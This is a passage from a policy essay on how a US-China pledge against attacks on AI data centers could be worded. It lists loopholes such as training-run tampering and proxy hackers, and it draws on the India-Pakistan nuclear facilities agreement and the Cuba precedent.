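Another reason to be careful with the evidence for narrow promises is that governments choose what to promise, and they tend to give up what they don't much want. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. If the United States had no plans in 2022 to blow up another satellite, it would have kept its pledge however clear the wording was. Kennedy may have had no wish to invade Cuba after October 1962. Narrow promises could therefore have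 a good record largely because governments had little wish to break them.

Reciprocity may also matter more than wording. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They think fear of such a response explains compliance better than whether an agreement is legally binding. The four promises also fit this explanation fairly well. India and Pakistan each have reactors that the other could hit, and their agreement has lasted. In the Algiers Accords, only the United States promised not to intervene, so Iran had no matching promise it could threaten to withdraw. The accords were binding and came with a tribunal, yet they restrained Washington less than an informal understanding about Cuba did.

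The most convincing model of the four is therefore the agreement between India and Pakistan, which protects a narrow set of targets against a broad range of methods. Its definition and lists draw a clear line, and its breadth gives neither side a reason to look for another weapon. Lamberth and Scharre describe something similar in the Cold War treaties that limited whole classes of missiles, although the two governments were worried about the nuclear warheads. A ban on only the nuclear-armed missiles would have been closer to that concern but harder to verify.

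### A ban on "destructive attacks" against data centers

Suppose the United States and China each promised not to carry out destructive attacks on the other's AI data centers. A summit could easily produce such a pledge, because it sounds firm and both governments could explain it in public. It would forbid a strike like Iran's on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, or a cyberattack that burned out the chips, but it would permit many other acts.

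| Act it would permit | Words that leave it out |
|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse | "Destructive", because the machines still work |
| Shutting off the cooling for a week while the chips power down safely | "Destructive", because the loss is temporary |
| Waiting inside the cooling or power controls | "Attacks", because nothing has happened yet |
| Adding a hidden shut-off to chips before delivery | "Attacks", at least until someone uses it |
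| Copying the model weights | "Destructive", because the owner keeps the original |
| Blowing up the substation that supplies the data center | "Data centers", because the substation is a separate site |
| Killing or threatening the engineers | "Data centers", because they are people |
| Giving money and tools to private hackers who do the damage | "Carry out", because the state only helped |
| Refusing to sell or rent chips | Both "destructive" and "attacks" |

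Negotiators might want to permit a few of these acts, most obviously refusing to sell chips, but also spying without stealing weights. Neither public would expect most of the other gaps. Paying private hackers closely resembles what the CIA did with Cuban exiles in 1963, and the word "encouraging" in the India-Pakistan agreement would cover such payments.

The undefined words would also cause disputes. Most large data centers do many jobs, so an attacker could claim it had hit a military computing site or an ordinary cloud provider. The word "destructive" would revive the old argument about whether erasing a half-trained model destroys anything when the hardware is unharmed.

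The value of such a ban depends on how good the substitutes are. An invasion would have removed Castro's government, and the CIA's five raids were a poor substitute for one, so Cuba gained a lot from a promise that didn't cover raids. For data centers, the substitutes may be nearly as good as the banned attack. In the invented example of a 100-day training run, destroying 30% of the developer's capacity delayed the work by 43 days, and secretly removing 20% delayed it by 25. A rival that gave up bombing for tampering would still get more than half of the delay, with much less risk of discovery.

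Supporters of MAIM could sign this ban with little change to their plans, because they doubt physical attacks would be needed. Mazarr doubts such attacks would work without nuclear weapons. If both are right, the two governments would be renouncing something neither expected to do, much as the United States did with satellite tests.

A public ban on physical attacks alone would still be better than nothing. A missile strike on a data center in Virginia or Guizhou could start a war, while a spoiled training run probably would not, and the ban would give a cautious official one more argument against a strike in a crisis. But leaders might present it as a promise not to sabotage each other's AI. A developer that later found Chinese or American code in its training cluster would then conclude that the pledge had failed, even though the other side had not broken it.

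Replacing "carry out destructive attacks on" with "alter, impair or destroy, or help anyone else to" would close several of the gaps. That leaves the question of what the ban protects, and "AI projects", the phrase in the broader wording proposed for covert tampering, is itself undefined. India and Pakistan's solution would work here too:

> By January 1 of every year, each state will give the other the locations of the data centers it considers part of its AI projects. Neither state may later claim that it did not know what a listed site was.

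Listing the largest AI data centers would reveal little, because they are visible from space and their owners often announce them. But listing secret sites would conflict with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure, and a general would object that it gives the rival targets. Each government would have to decide whether to list these sites. If it left one out, the rival could attack it and then claim to have mistaken the building for a warehouse.
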